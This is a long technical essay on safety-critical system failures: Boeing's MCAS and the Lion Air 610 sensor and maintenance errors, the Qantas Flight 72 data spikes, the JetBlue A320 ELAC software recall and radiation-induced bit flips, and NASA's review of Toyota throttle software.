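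The angle also goes to MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which Boeing added to the MAX to improve its handling at high angles of attack. MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle passes a threshold, MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. One activation could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, out of a total range of about 17 degrees. Pilots can stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but in the original software MCAS acted again five seconds later if the measured angle was still high. A sensor that always read 21 degrees too high could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly.

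Two other features made the behaviour harder to understand. On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally interrupts nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to work when the pilot is pulling back. Only one of the two flight control computers runs MCAS on each flight, using the sensor on its own side. The left computer runs it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternate. With a bad left sensor, the nose-down trim could disappear on the next flight without any repair.

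### The first sensor

The first faults involved a different angle-of-attack sensor from the one on the accident flight. On 9 October, the left air-data unit intermittently recorded an out-of-range angle-of-attack signal. From 26 October, amber flags began to replace the speed and altitude on the captain's display. KNKT reconstructed the following sequence from the aircraft's log and stored messages.

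| Flight | What the crew reported | What the mechanics did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjin to Manado | No speed or altitude on the captain's display | Ran a self-test of the stall-warning computer, which passed, and erased the message |
| Manado to Denpasar | The same | The same |
| Denpasar to Lombok and back | No such fault | No related work |
| Denpasar to Manado | The same fault, with two trim warning lights | Found messages about the angle-of-attack signal; reset circuit breakers and checked connectors |
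| Manado to Denpasar | The same, and the automatic throttle disconnected during take-off | Reset circuit breakers, then replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor |
| Denpasar to Jakarta | Speed and altitude disagreement, and the feel-pressure light | Flushed air-pressure modules and cleaned a connector |

The mechanics' first steps were reasonable, given the messages they found. The first message concerned the stall-warning computer, and the procedure for it was to test that computer. But twice the self-test failed and then passed after a mechanic reset the circuit breakers, much as resets had hidden the fault on Airbus's A320. The full procedure had 14 steps, including a wiring check that the engineer in Manado skipped because of rain and the risk of lightning.

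Investigators later found an intermittent break in the wiring of one of the old sensor's resolvers. In the laboratory it worked above about 60°C and failed below that. On the first two flights in the table, the data disappeared in cruise, when the measured air temperature reached about −20°C. (The sensor has a heater, so the coil was presumably much warmer than the air.)

Before the last flight from Manado, the crew asked for more work on the fault, and the engineer suggested leaving it for Denpasar. The recorder shows that the captain's speed and altitude readings were already missing when the left engine started, about seven minutes before take-off. Lion Air's list of equipment that may be out of order did not include either instrument. Its maintenance manual barred an aircraft with a repeated defect from returning to service until mechanics had corrected the root cause. The South China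 Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that investigators thought the airline should have grounded the aircraft after these faults.

The engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor because the problem kept returning. This was the right part to replace, but the spare had a more dangerous fault. The old sensor's signal dropped out, so the electronics could detect the failure and mark the data as invalid. The new sensor sent a steady signal that looked normal but was wrong. On the last two flights, the recorder showed no failure of the left sensor or its air-data unit.

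### How a 21-degree error passed two tests

The spare sensor had come from another 737, operated by Malindo Air. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had replaced the sensor's worn vane in 2017, recalibrated it and recorded satisfactory test results.

Investigators who visited the shop after the crash showed how the error could have arisen. Each resolver should read 45 degrees when the vane is at its zero position. Xtra's measuring instrument had an "absolute" setting, which shows the true angle, and a "relative" setting, which shows the change from the angle at the moment of switching. In the demonstration, the instrument read 25 degrees when it was switched to relative, so the display fell to zero. The technician then turned each resolver until the display showed 45 degrees, which put it at a true angle of 70 degrees. Both resolvers now had the same 25-degree error, so comparing them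 would not have revealed it, and the sensor passed the shop's final tests.

KNKT presents this as a possible explanation, because nobody recorded the switch's position during the actual repair. The manufacturer's manual recommended a different instrument but allowed equivalents, and the local office of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had accepted Xtra's choice. Xtra had no written instructions for using its instrument.

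The second chance to catch the error came in Denpasar. The recommended test fixture wasn't available there, so the engineer used an approved alternative, which involves moving the vane to its upper stop, centre and lower stop and reading each angle on the stall-warning computer. Boeing and US investigators later tried this test on another MAX, using a sensor deliberately misaligned by about 33 degrees. At the centre position, the computer showed −31.9 degrees, while the limit was ±5 degrees. The Lion Air sensor's error of 21 degrees should also have been obvious.

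The engineer called the test result satisfactory but did not record the angles, which FlightGlobal reports the maintenance company's procedures required. The engineer also gave investigators photographs, but one of the captain's display was taken before the spare had arrived, and those of the stall-warning computer came from a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish whether the engineer had done the test properly.

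### The flight to Jakarta

The aircraft left Denpasar late on 28 October. The stick shaker started during takeoff and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later. The captain handed control to the first officer, then compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument and found that his own was wrong.

Once the flaps were up, the stabiliser began moving nose-down whenever the first officer stopped trimming. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure in which the trim motor runs without a command, and disconnected the motor with its cut-out switches. A few minutes later he reconnected it. The nose-down trim returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again, and the crew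 trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

Switching the motor off, on and off again showed that the nose-down movement depended on the electric trim system, but the next mechanic never learned about this test. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported the speed and altitude messages and the feel-pressure light. He left out the runaway trim, the cut-out switches and the stick shaker, which he thought was a consequence of the other faults. After landing, the crew returned the switches to normal, so a mechanic entering the cockpit would not have found them in the cut-out position.

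The captain mentioned the trim in a separate report to the airline's safety department, writing that the "STS" was "running to the wrong direction". STS is the Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS. The department reviewed reports during office hours and acknowledged this one at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the crash.

### The work that night

Boeing's manuals give each fault an eight-digit code that leads a mechanic to the matching procedure. Lion Air did not require pilots to report these codes, and the captain's log entry had none. Without a code, a mechanic searches the manual by words. When KNKT searched for "IAS Disagree", the name of the speed message, the search returned two tasks with the exact phrase and 737 tasks with at least one of the words.

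The mechanic in Jakarta dealt with the symptoms separately. He or she flushed the left air-pressure modules to address the altitude message, and cleaned an electrical connector on the computer that controls the feel of the column to address the feel-pressure light. Both systems passed their tests, and the mechanic released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m.

The procedures for speed and altitude disagreement list the angle-of-attack sensor fifth among six possible causes, which the manual orders by likelihood. But they call only for a visual inspection of the sensor, which can't reveal a calibration error. Procedures for faults in the angle-of-attack signal include measuring the vane's angle, and KNKT concluded that only the tasks for angle-of-attack disagreement could have fixed the aircraft.

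A warning called "AOA DISAGREE" should have directed the crew and the mechanic to those tasks. It appears if the two angle-of-attack sensors' readings differ by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. They differed by about 21 degrees throughout the flight from Denpasar, but the warning did not appear. Boeing had specified it for every MAX, but the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

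MCAS was also missing from the flight manual and from pilot training. The pilots could see the stabiliser moving, but they had no description of a function that would move it repeatedly in response to a high angle-of-attack reading. Earlier research on automation surprise had concerned modes that pilots misunderstood or forgot, whereas these pilots had had no chance to learn about MCAS. The captain sensibly guessed that the speed difference had upset the trim, but the faulty sensor had caused both problems.

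### The last flight

The same warnings began as Flight 610 took off at about 6:20 the next morning. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and the controller answered 900 feet. This was almost certainly not an independent check, because the radar display shows the altitude that the aircraft transmits.

When the flaps retracted, automatic trim ran for about 10 seconds and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 units to 3.8 (a unit is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim). The captain called for the flaps to be extended again. About three minutes later they were fully retracted once more, and MCAS resumed. Meanwhile, the first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. That checklist could not have led him to the trim problem, which was covered by the runaway-stabiliser checklist.

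For five minutes the captain countered MCAS with the trim switches, usually bringing the stabiliser back above 5 units. He then asked the first officer to take over, but KNKT's transcript does not record him explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts, and the nose-down movements accumulated.

| Local time | Movement | Trim afterwards, in units |
|---|---|---|
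| 6:31:00 | Automatic nose-down, 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) |
| 6:31:08 | First officer nose-up, 1 second | 3.5 |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS nose-down, 3 seconds | 2.9 |
| 6:31:19 | First officer nose-up, 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS nose-down, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 6:31:36 | First officer nose-up, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS nose-down, 4 seconds | 0.3 |

By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and the recording ended at 6:31:54.

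### How the investigators divided responsibility

KNKT lists nine contributing factors without ranking them. Five concern design and certification: wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, an incomplete review of the warnings that one failure could cause, dependence on a single sensor, the lack of information about MCAS, and the inactive disagreement warning. Two concern the sensor's calibration and the installation test. The other two are the omissions from the log and the last crew's difficulty managing the emergency.

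The assumptions about pilots date from 2012, when Boeing tested unwanted MCAS movements in a simulator and rated the hazard "major", two grades below "catastrophic". MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at the time. In 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed and, after further simulator tests and engineering analysis, kept the rating. The tests moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots dealt with the nose-down movement without the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings that made the real problem hard to identify.

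Boeing told investigators that pilots could easily recognise unwanted trim from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column, and would then follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure. It described the disagreement warning as supplementary information. Fortune (2018) reported that, soon after the crash, the three largest US pilot unions and Lion Air's operations director complained about a lack of information, while Boeing rejected suggestions that it could have told customers more about MCAS. Flightradar24 quotes part of Boeing's response to the final report, in which the company said it was addressing the safety recommendations.

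Xtra stopped repairing this model of sensor shortly after the crash. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate in October 2019 (Insurance Journal, 2019). Xtra disagreed with the FAA's findings and said the revocation did not mean it was responsible for the accident.

The pilot James Albright (2019) puts more weight on the role of the crew and the airline, though he also calls it foolhardy to let MCAS depend on one sensor. He argues that the pilots could have survived by using the cut-out switches, or by leaving the flaps out and returning to land, and that Lion Air had given them too little training. The previous night's flight supports his argument, because that crew regained control without knowing about MCAS, but they had a third pilot to help. Weak training helps explain the crash, but it doesn't justify the assumption in Boeing's hazard rating that ordinary crews would recognise the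 problem quickly.

### Ethiopian Airlines and the redesign

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told MAX pilots to treat this kind of nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor had jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, the crew used the cut-out switches, as the runaway-stabiliser procedure required, but then found that trimming by hand was not working.

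The two crashes killed 346 people. Within a week of the second, MAX flights had stopped worldwide. Malaysiakini carried a Reuters report that the first Lion Air families to settle would receive at least $1.2 million each, and that Boeing faced about 100 lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines.

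The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. Identifying the faulty sensor by voting would take at least three sensors, and even then it would only sometimes work, but MCAS can be turned off without identifying it. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and its action is limited so that pilots can always counter it with the control column. Boeing also made the disagreement warning work on every MAX, and pilots now train for MCAS failures in a simulator. Airlines had to test each aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors before returning it to service.

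## Two Airbus pitch-downs: corrupted data that left no lasting fault

Boeing's MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and the sensor fault on Lion Air Flight 610 persisted, so a careful ground test could have exposed it. The Airbus A330 compares three angle-of-attack readings, which should protect it against a single wrong one, but on 7 October 2008 wrong readings from one unit made a Qantas A330 pitch down twice. The unit worked normally after a restart. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down in smooth air. Mechanics replaced a flight computer and the system passed its test, but a month later Airbus warned that solar radiation could corrupt data in thousands of similar aircraft. Neither investigation has reported a broken part that explains the pitch-downs.

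### Qantas Flight 72

Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which supply other systems with air data, such as speed, altitude and angle of attack, and inertial data, such as pitch. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one ADIRU began to mix wrong values with correct ones at 12:40:26 local time. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control.

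Stall and overspeed warnings began to sound, although nothing else suggested that the aircraft was near either condition. The captain's speed and altitude readings fluctuated, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady, so the captain relied on those.

The nose dropped at 12:42:27. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It reached 8.4 degrees nose-down and descended 690 feet before he could return it to its altitude. The flight recorder measured a vertical acceleration of −0.8 g, at which the cabin drops faster than people fall, so anyone without a seat belt hits the ceiling. At least 60 seated passengers had their belts unfastened.

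A second, milder dive began at 12:45:08, and the aircraft lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The messages gave the crew little useful information. One reported a fault in the inertial part of ADIRU 1, but none reported a fault in the air-data part, which was the source of the wrong angles of attack. New messages kept appearing at the top of the list faster than the crew could deal with them, and the crew could not silence the alarms.

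### How a spike got past three readings

On the A330, three primary computers control the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. The computers also act without a pilot's command to prevent a stall, so they need a reliable angle of attack. They use a form of voting, comparing each of three independent readings with the median, or middle value, so that they can reject a single wrong one. If the readings are 2.3, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, the median is 2.3 and the third reading is clearly wrong.

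The computers normally used the average of readings 1 and 2, rather than the median of all three, and limited how fast that average could change. If reading 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the reading was still too far from the median one second after it strayed, they rejected that source of air data and used the average of the other two readings from then on.

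These rules handled a reading that jumped and stayed wrong, one that drifted steadily, and one that spiked briefly. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next values of readings 1 and 2 as valid and immediately used their average, without the usual limit on its rate of change. A second spike at that moment therefore directly affected the calculation.

Airbus reproduced the first dive in an engineering simulation. Times in the timeline below are measured from the start of the first spike, and reading 3 stays normal throughout.

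| Time | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (average) |
| 0 seconds: first spike begins | Far from 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (remembered) |
| Less than 1 second: first spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (remembered) |
| 1.2 seconds: a second spike is present | 50.6° | 2.3° | **About 26°** (average) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
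| After 1.6 seconds: second spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually to 2.3° |

The 26 degrees is the average of 50.6 and 2.3, rounded down. The one-second timer never ran out because each spike lasted less than a second. The limit on the rate of change, which normally smooths the data, prolonged the error by making the false angle fall slowly after the spike ended.

Averaging also made an implausible reading look valid. If the calculated angle had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a degraded mode without the main stall protection. The reading was 50.6 degrees, but the average was 26, so the stall protection stayed active and moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down. Another function, which counteracts the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, added 6 degrees. The total of 10 degrees matches the elevator movement on the flight recorder.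 Both functions overrode the captain's sidestick for about 1.8 seconds.

If the computers had used the median at every step, their value would have stayed at 2.3 degrees. A three-way vote can still fail if two readings go wrong together by similar amounts, because they outvote the correct one. Airbus had considered that case during development and judged it extremely improbable, but it had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from a single ADIRU.

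Having three computers didn't help either. Duplicates protect an aircraft when one computer breaks, but all three processed the angle of attack by the same rules, so they shared any mistake in those rules. Computer 1 was in charge during the first dive and computer 2 at the start of the second.

### Fault messages from working computers

Each primary computer has a command channel that moves the elevators and a monitoring channel that checks the result against its own calculation. The two channels read the ADIRUs at slightly different times. When a spike got through, they briefly calculated different angles of attack, so the monitoring channel detected a mismatch between the elevators' position and its own calculation.

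After the first dive began, computer 1 reported a pitch fault and gave up control of the elevators. Computer 3 took over as master, reported a fault within seconds and handed over to computer 2. The crew followed the instructions on their display and switched computer 3 off and on again. During the second dive, computers 2 and 3 both reported faults. Control returned to computer 1, which could act as master only in a degraded mode because of its earlier fault. The automatic trim stopped working, which led the crew to misidentify the aircraft's degraded mode.

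All of these messages were consistent with how Airbus had designed the computers to respond. A mechanic who took them literally would have started with the primary computers, and there was no fault message for the air-data part of ADIRU 1. The monitoring did help during the second dive, since Airbus's reconstruction matched the recorded movement only if the switch to the degraded mode removed the stall protection partway through, leaving at most 6 degrees of nose-down elevator.

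The investigators could not identify the cause from the fault list, so they relied on Airbus to work backwards from the flight recorder data. Airbus first entered the recorded elevator movements into a simulation. These movements fully explained the aircraft's motion, which ruled out turbulence. Airbus then entered the pilots' sidestick movements, which could not have moved the elevators that way. Finally, it simulated spikes in the angle-of-attack data and varied the length of the second spike. The simulated elevator movements matched the recorded ones when that spike lasted about 0.4 seconds.

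The second dive was harder to reproduce. Airbus could not match it with a single 1.2-second hold, whatever spikes it tried, and needed at least four spikes and two holds. A more complicated scenario is easier to fit to the data, so this match alone is less convincing than the first. Together with the fault messages and the recorded spikes, though, the simulations are strong evidence.

### One quantity under another's label

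An ADIRU sends each measurement as a number with a label that identifies the quantity and a code that shows whether the data is valid. The ATSB found that the processor module in ADIRU 1 had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. For instance, it might send an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. Such a message looks normal to the receiving computer because only the pairing of number and label is wrong.

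The unit could mark data as invalid only when one of its own checks failed. Its built-in tests covered almost every problem that could occur, including the failures that Airbus had identified, but none checked for this kind of error in the air data, so the unit sent out the wrong angles marked as valid. The errors in the inertial data were more systematic. The unit detected them, and this produced the only message that named ADIRU 1.

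The unit continued to malfunction until someone switched off its power, and then it worked normally. Investigators never established the exact mechanism. A workshop that tested the unit only after a restart could reasonably have recorded "no fault found".

The same ADIRU had already produced the same kind of spikes on the same aircraft on 12 September 2006, and it was still flying two years later. A different ADIRU on another Qantas A330 produced them on 27 December 2008. According to the ATSB, the aircraft did not dive in either case, which fits the explanation of Flight 72, since a spike gets through only if it arrives at a particular moment.

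The investigators considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration, and electromagnetic interference as possible triggers. The interference might have come from the aircraft itself, from something else on board, or from a naval communication station near Learmonth. They judged each trigger unlikely, based on several kinds of evidence.

The remaining possible cause was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip in the processor module. A single-event upset occurs when such a particle changes a stored bit without damaging the chip. Such an upset would explain why the unit recovered after a restart, but the investigators had too little evidence to decide whether a particle was involved. Ruling out other explanations does not prove this one, especially when nobody knows exactly what went wrong inside the unit.

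Chance particle strikes also can't explain why two of the three known events involved the same ADIRU. If 1,000 identical units had shared the flying equally, the probability of any two of three random events occurring in the same unit would be about 0.3%. The investigators concluded that a rare trigger had probably combined with a slight hardware weakness that only a few units were likely to have. All three events also happened at one airline, but the investigators found nothing in its aircraft, operations or maintenance to explain this.

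### Three events in 128 million hours

ADIRUs of this model had run for more than 128 million hours with these three events, or about one every 43 million hours. At that rate, an aircraft with three units that flies 4,000 hours a year would average more than 3,500 years between events, so a workshop can't wait for the fault to recur on the bench. A suspect unit may fail more often than average, but this one had gone two years between its known events.

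The aircraft also met its safety requirements. The rules allow a failure to be more frequent if its effects are less severe, and the ATSB classed the dive as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". The flight computers could not have commanded such a dive close to the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after two seconds of high readings, and the other function works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear retracted. When Airbus simulated the dive from just above 500 feet at approach speed, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even when the crew did nothing. One such dive in more than 28 million flight hours was within the permitted range.

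Airbus developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992, and its peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations did not reveal the weakness. After learning of the weakness, Airbus changed how the primary computers process angle of attack and other ADIRU data. It did not need to know what had disturbed the ADIRU, because the computers only had to reject the spikes. Northrop Grumman, which made the ADIRU, could not design the fault out of the unit without knowing the mechanism, so it improved the built-in test to make it more likely to detect the fault.

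### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in clear weather and smooth air, when its nose dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US National Transportation Safety Board records.

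The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs. The recurring pitch warning that mechanics kept clearing with resets in the earlier A320 case also came from an ELAC. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reproduces the airline's maintenance report on Flight 1230. The aircraft had recorded a pitch fault in ELAC 2, and the autopilot had stayed on. The mechanics queried the system that collects flight-control data, and technical support staff identified ELAC 2 as the cause from the flight recorder's data. The mechanics replaced it and wrote: "Test passed. No further faults noted at this time."

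This was better diagnostic work than the Lion Air mechanics had done, since JetBlue had a specific fault message and used the recorder. But the test showed only that the system worked with the new computer. It could not reveal a software weakness that appears only when something corrupts the data. If the new ELAC ran the same software version as the old one, the aircraft returned to service with the same weakness.

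A French notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, passes on the first information from the US authorities. It describes an uncontrolled pitch-down that lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", when one computer takes over from the other. The wording leaves open whether the switchover caused the dive or was a response to an earlier failure of ELAC 2. The later US summary refers instead to "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor".

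### Six thousand aircraft go back one version

On 28 November 2025, Airbus alerted airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that one type of ELAC hardware, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions of the software did not have this vulnerability. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made this mandatory the same day.

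The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. On many, mechanics could load the old software into both computers. On others, the computers or wiring did not allow this, so mechanics had to replace both units. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* that most aircraft needed only the simple update, but they counted about 1,000 older ones separately.

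The work itself was cheap. The US directive, in the Federal Register (2026), covers 2,007 American aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. It estimates three hours of labour per aircraft, or $255 each and $140,250 for all 550. The estimate excludes replacement computers, for which the US authorities had no price, and the cost of any cancelled flights.

The withdrawn software was part of a safety improvement. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists L104 as new, and the alert links it to the first step of the Safety Beyond Standard programme. According to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), one upgrade in that programme limits how far the nose can rise after the aircraft has lost its normal protections, which delays a stall if a pilot keeps pulling back. The alert does not specify which functions L104 added.

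### What Airbus has and has not explained

AirInsight quotes Airbus as telling the press that its analysis of the incident had shown that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". This can happen to an A320 with L104, but Airbus did not say that a solar flare or any other radiation struck Flight 1230. Airbus has not published the evidence that would connect radiation to the incident, such as which data changed and how the change reached the elevators.

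The authorities have been more cautious about the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, calls a malfunction of the ELAC a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. Investigators have examined the aircraft's ELACs at Thales, the French company that developed them, and have sent other parts to their manufacturers, but NTSB Reports still lists the US investigation as ongoing.

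There is also no sign yet of a corrected version of L104. The July directive still bars L104 and names only L103+ as a replacement, though it also permits "any subsequent ELAC" that Airbus approves for installation. The recall therefore removed a suspected cause without fully explaining it, much as Airbus had protected the A330 from spikes whose origin nobody knew. Even if the recall has ended the danger, that won't show exactly what the danger was. Reverting to L103+ was still reasonable, because it was quick and Airbus considered that version unaffected.

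New software could make a computer more sensitive to radiation, even though radiation acts on the hardware, because a flipped bit does harm only if the program uses it before overwriting or correcting it. Suppose a new function moves the elevators whenever one stored flag is set. The chip is no more likely to suffer a flipped bit than before, but a flip in that flag can now cause a dangerous elevator movement. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* similarly suggested that a condition in new software could in theory be more susceptible than anything in earlier versions.

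In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Dewi Daniels (2026), an engineer who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channel or channels did not cross-check, and that its software lacked sufficient protection, such as triple copies of critical data. He presents this as a guess. It fits what Airbus has said, but other design mistakes would fit too.

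He is also surprised that an upset occurred so soon after the release of L104, and infers that upsets are relatively common and that most aircraft systems tolerate them well. The timing is weak evidence for this. Airbus was already offering L104 in February 2024, some 20 months before the incident. Even a very rare event can also occur within a short time in a large fleet, since 6,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate 18 million hours annually.

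### Defences against a flipped bit

Satellites often carry chips that can withstand radiation, but Daniels explains that airliners do without them because they are larger, heavier and slower, and use more power. Designers of aircraft systems instead assume that bits will sometimes flip, and try to make the flips harmless.

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. In a small version, the Hamming code, each block of seven bits holds four data bits and three check bits. The positions in a block are numbered 1 to 7, and the check bits are set so that each of the following groups of positions contains an even number of ones.

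| Check | Positions it covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail while check 1 still passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the bad bit, and the memory flips that bit back. Two flips in the same seven bits would defeat this code because the sum would give the wrong position. Error-correcting memory also doesn't protect against flips inside the processor, in the registers or cache that hold the numbers it is working on.

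Voting between channels covers many of those cases. Three channels do the same calculation, and if a particle disturbs one, the other two outvote it. Daniels calls this redundancy the main defence in aircraft systems. It works because a single particle is very unlikely to disturb two channels in the same way at the same time. Voting gives no protection against a rule that is wrong in every channel, as Flight 72 showed.

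Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels helped write the program that raises and lowers the landing gear of the Airbus A380. European regulators required protection in the software even though the system already had several channels. His team identified the critical data and kept three copies of each item, one of them with every bit inverted. The number 5, for example, is 00000101 in eight bits, so the program would store that pattern twice and 11111010 once. If a particle changed the first copy to 00000111, the second copy and the re-inverted third would still equal 5, and the program could restore the first. The inverted copy also helps if a disturbance sets all three copies to the same pattern, because the third would no longer be the inverse of the others.

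The industry guidance that Daniels summarises includes many smaller measures. Programs can repeat a calculation, filter their inputs, rewrite a device's settings at intervals in case one has changed, use a watchdog to reset a processor that has stopped, and repeat a failed built-in test to confirm the failure before reporting it. Each measure makes a passing disturbance less likely to affect the machine or cause a false alarm, but it also removes evidence of the disturbance unless the program keeps a record.

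The A380 program counted every corruption it found and stored the count in memory that survives a loss of power. Daniels suspects that upsets are quite common, especially at cruising altitude, but says it would be interesting to know how often they have occurred in practice. Even a developer who built such a counter may never see the totals from aircraft in service.

These totals would be useful to mechanics as well as designers. Random particle strikes should be spread fairly evenly over units that fly similar routes for similar hours. If one unit had corrected 40 errors while the others had corrected two or three, a workshop would have a reason to keep it off the aircraft, even if it passed every bench test. A count for each memory location would also help, since repeated errors in one place suggest a weak component. But a program can count only the errors it checks for, so these counts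 would not have caught the Qantas ADIRU unless its software could recognise a value under the wrong label as an error.

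## Toyota's unintended acceleration: experts who disagreed about the same software

Drivers who reported that a Toyota had accelerated by itself rarely had evidence as good as the flight recorder data from Qantas Flight 72, which showed that the pilots had not commanded the dives. Toyota began replacing the Camry's throttle cable with electronics in the 2002 model year, and by 2010 complaints had led to recalls, hearings in Congress and lawsuits. Two teams then studied the engine software of the 2005 Camry. NASA's engineers found no software defect that would open the throttle by itself. Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer hired by people suing Toyota, concluded that one corrupted bit could leave the throttle stuck open.

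### Two processors in series

In the Camry's engine control module, a second processor, the monitor, checks the main one. NASA describes the two as working in series, so both must agree before the motor can open the throttle, and either can cut the motor's power. The monitor checks that the main processor is running, that the data they share is consistent and that the motor is behaving normally, but it doesn't repeat the main processor's calculation.

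The fail-safe modes add further protection. The fuel cut, for example, works at any throttle valve position and needs only one of the two pedal sensors to show that the driver's foot is off the accelerator.

A fault can get past all of this if it looks like a driver pressing the pedal. NASA identified two theoretical ways this could happen. Two electrical faults might together imitate a valid pedal signal, or the main processor's software might open the throttle while still managing fuel and ignition correctly, restarting its watchdog and exchanging normal data with the monitor.

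### What NASA examined

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, enlisted NASA in March 2010 to find out whether the throttle system had weaknesses that could cause unintended acceleration, and whether these could realistically occur in customers' cars. NHTSA had received 426,911 complaints about all makes of vehicle from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 9,698 concerned unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyota's vehicles.

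NASA's software team spent four months on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry's code, which ran to more than 280,000 lines. The team relied heavily on three static analysis tools, Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno, which inspect source code without running it. Such a tool can follow the possible paths through a function and report, for example, a path that uses a variable before giving it a value. These tools can cover far more code than a human reader, but they find only the kinds of mistake they are built to look for. Toyota followed its own coding rules, which standard tools did not check, so the team had to inspect some code by hand.

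Static analysis is weaker on faults that depend on the order in which tasks run, so the team used Spin for these, a model checker like the one Rushby used on the autopilot. It also built simulations of the throttle functions, compared them with real cars, and calculated the longest time tasks could take.

Other engineers tested six Camrys whose owners had complained. They exposed the cars to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up. The engineers could raise the engine speed only by separating the two pedal-signal wires from their bundle and feeding a strong signal into both, which would not happen on the road.

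### Tin whiskers and double faults

NASA examined a faulty accelerator pedal that one owner had kept from her car and found a tin whisker connecting the two pedal signals. Tin whiskers are thin metal crystals that can grow from tin-plated surfaces. As the engineers handled the pedal, the resistance between the signals fell from about 3.5 million ohms and settled near 248 ohms. This was the partial short circuit whose fault code did not return after the engineers cleared it.

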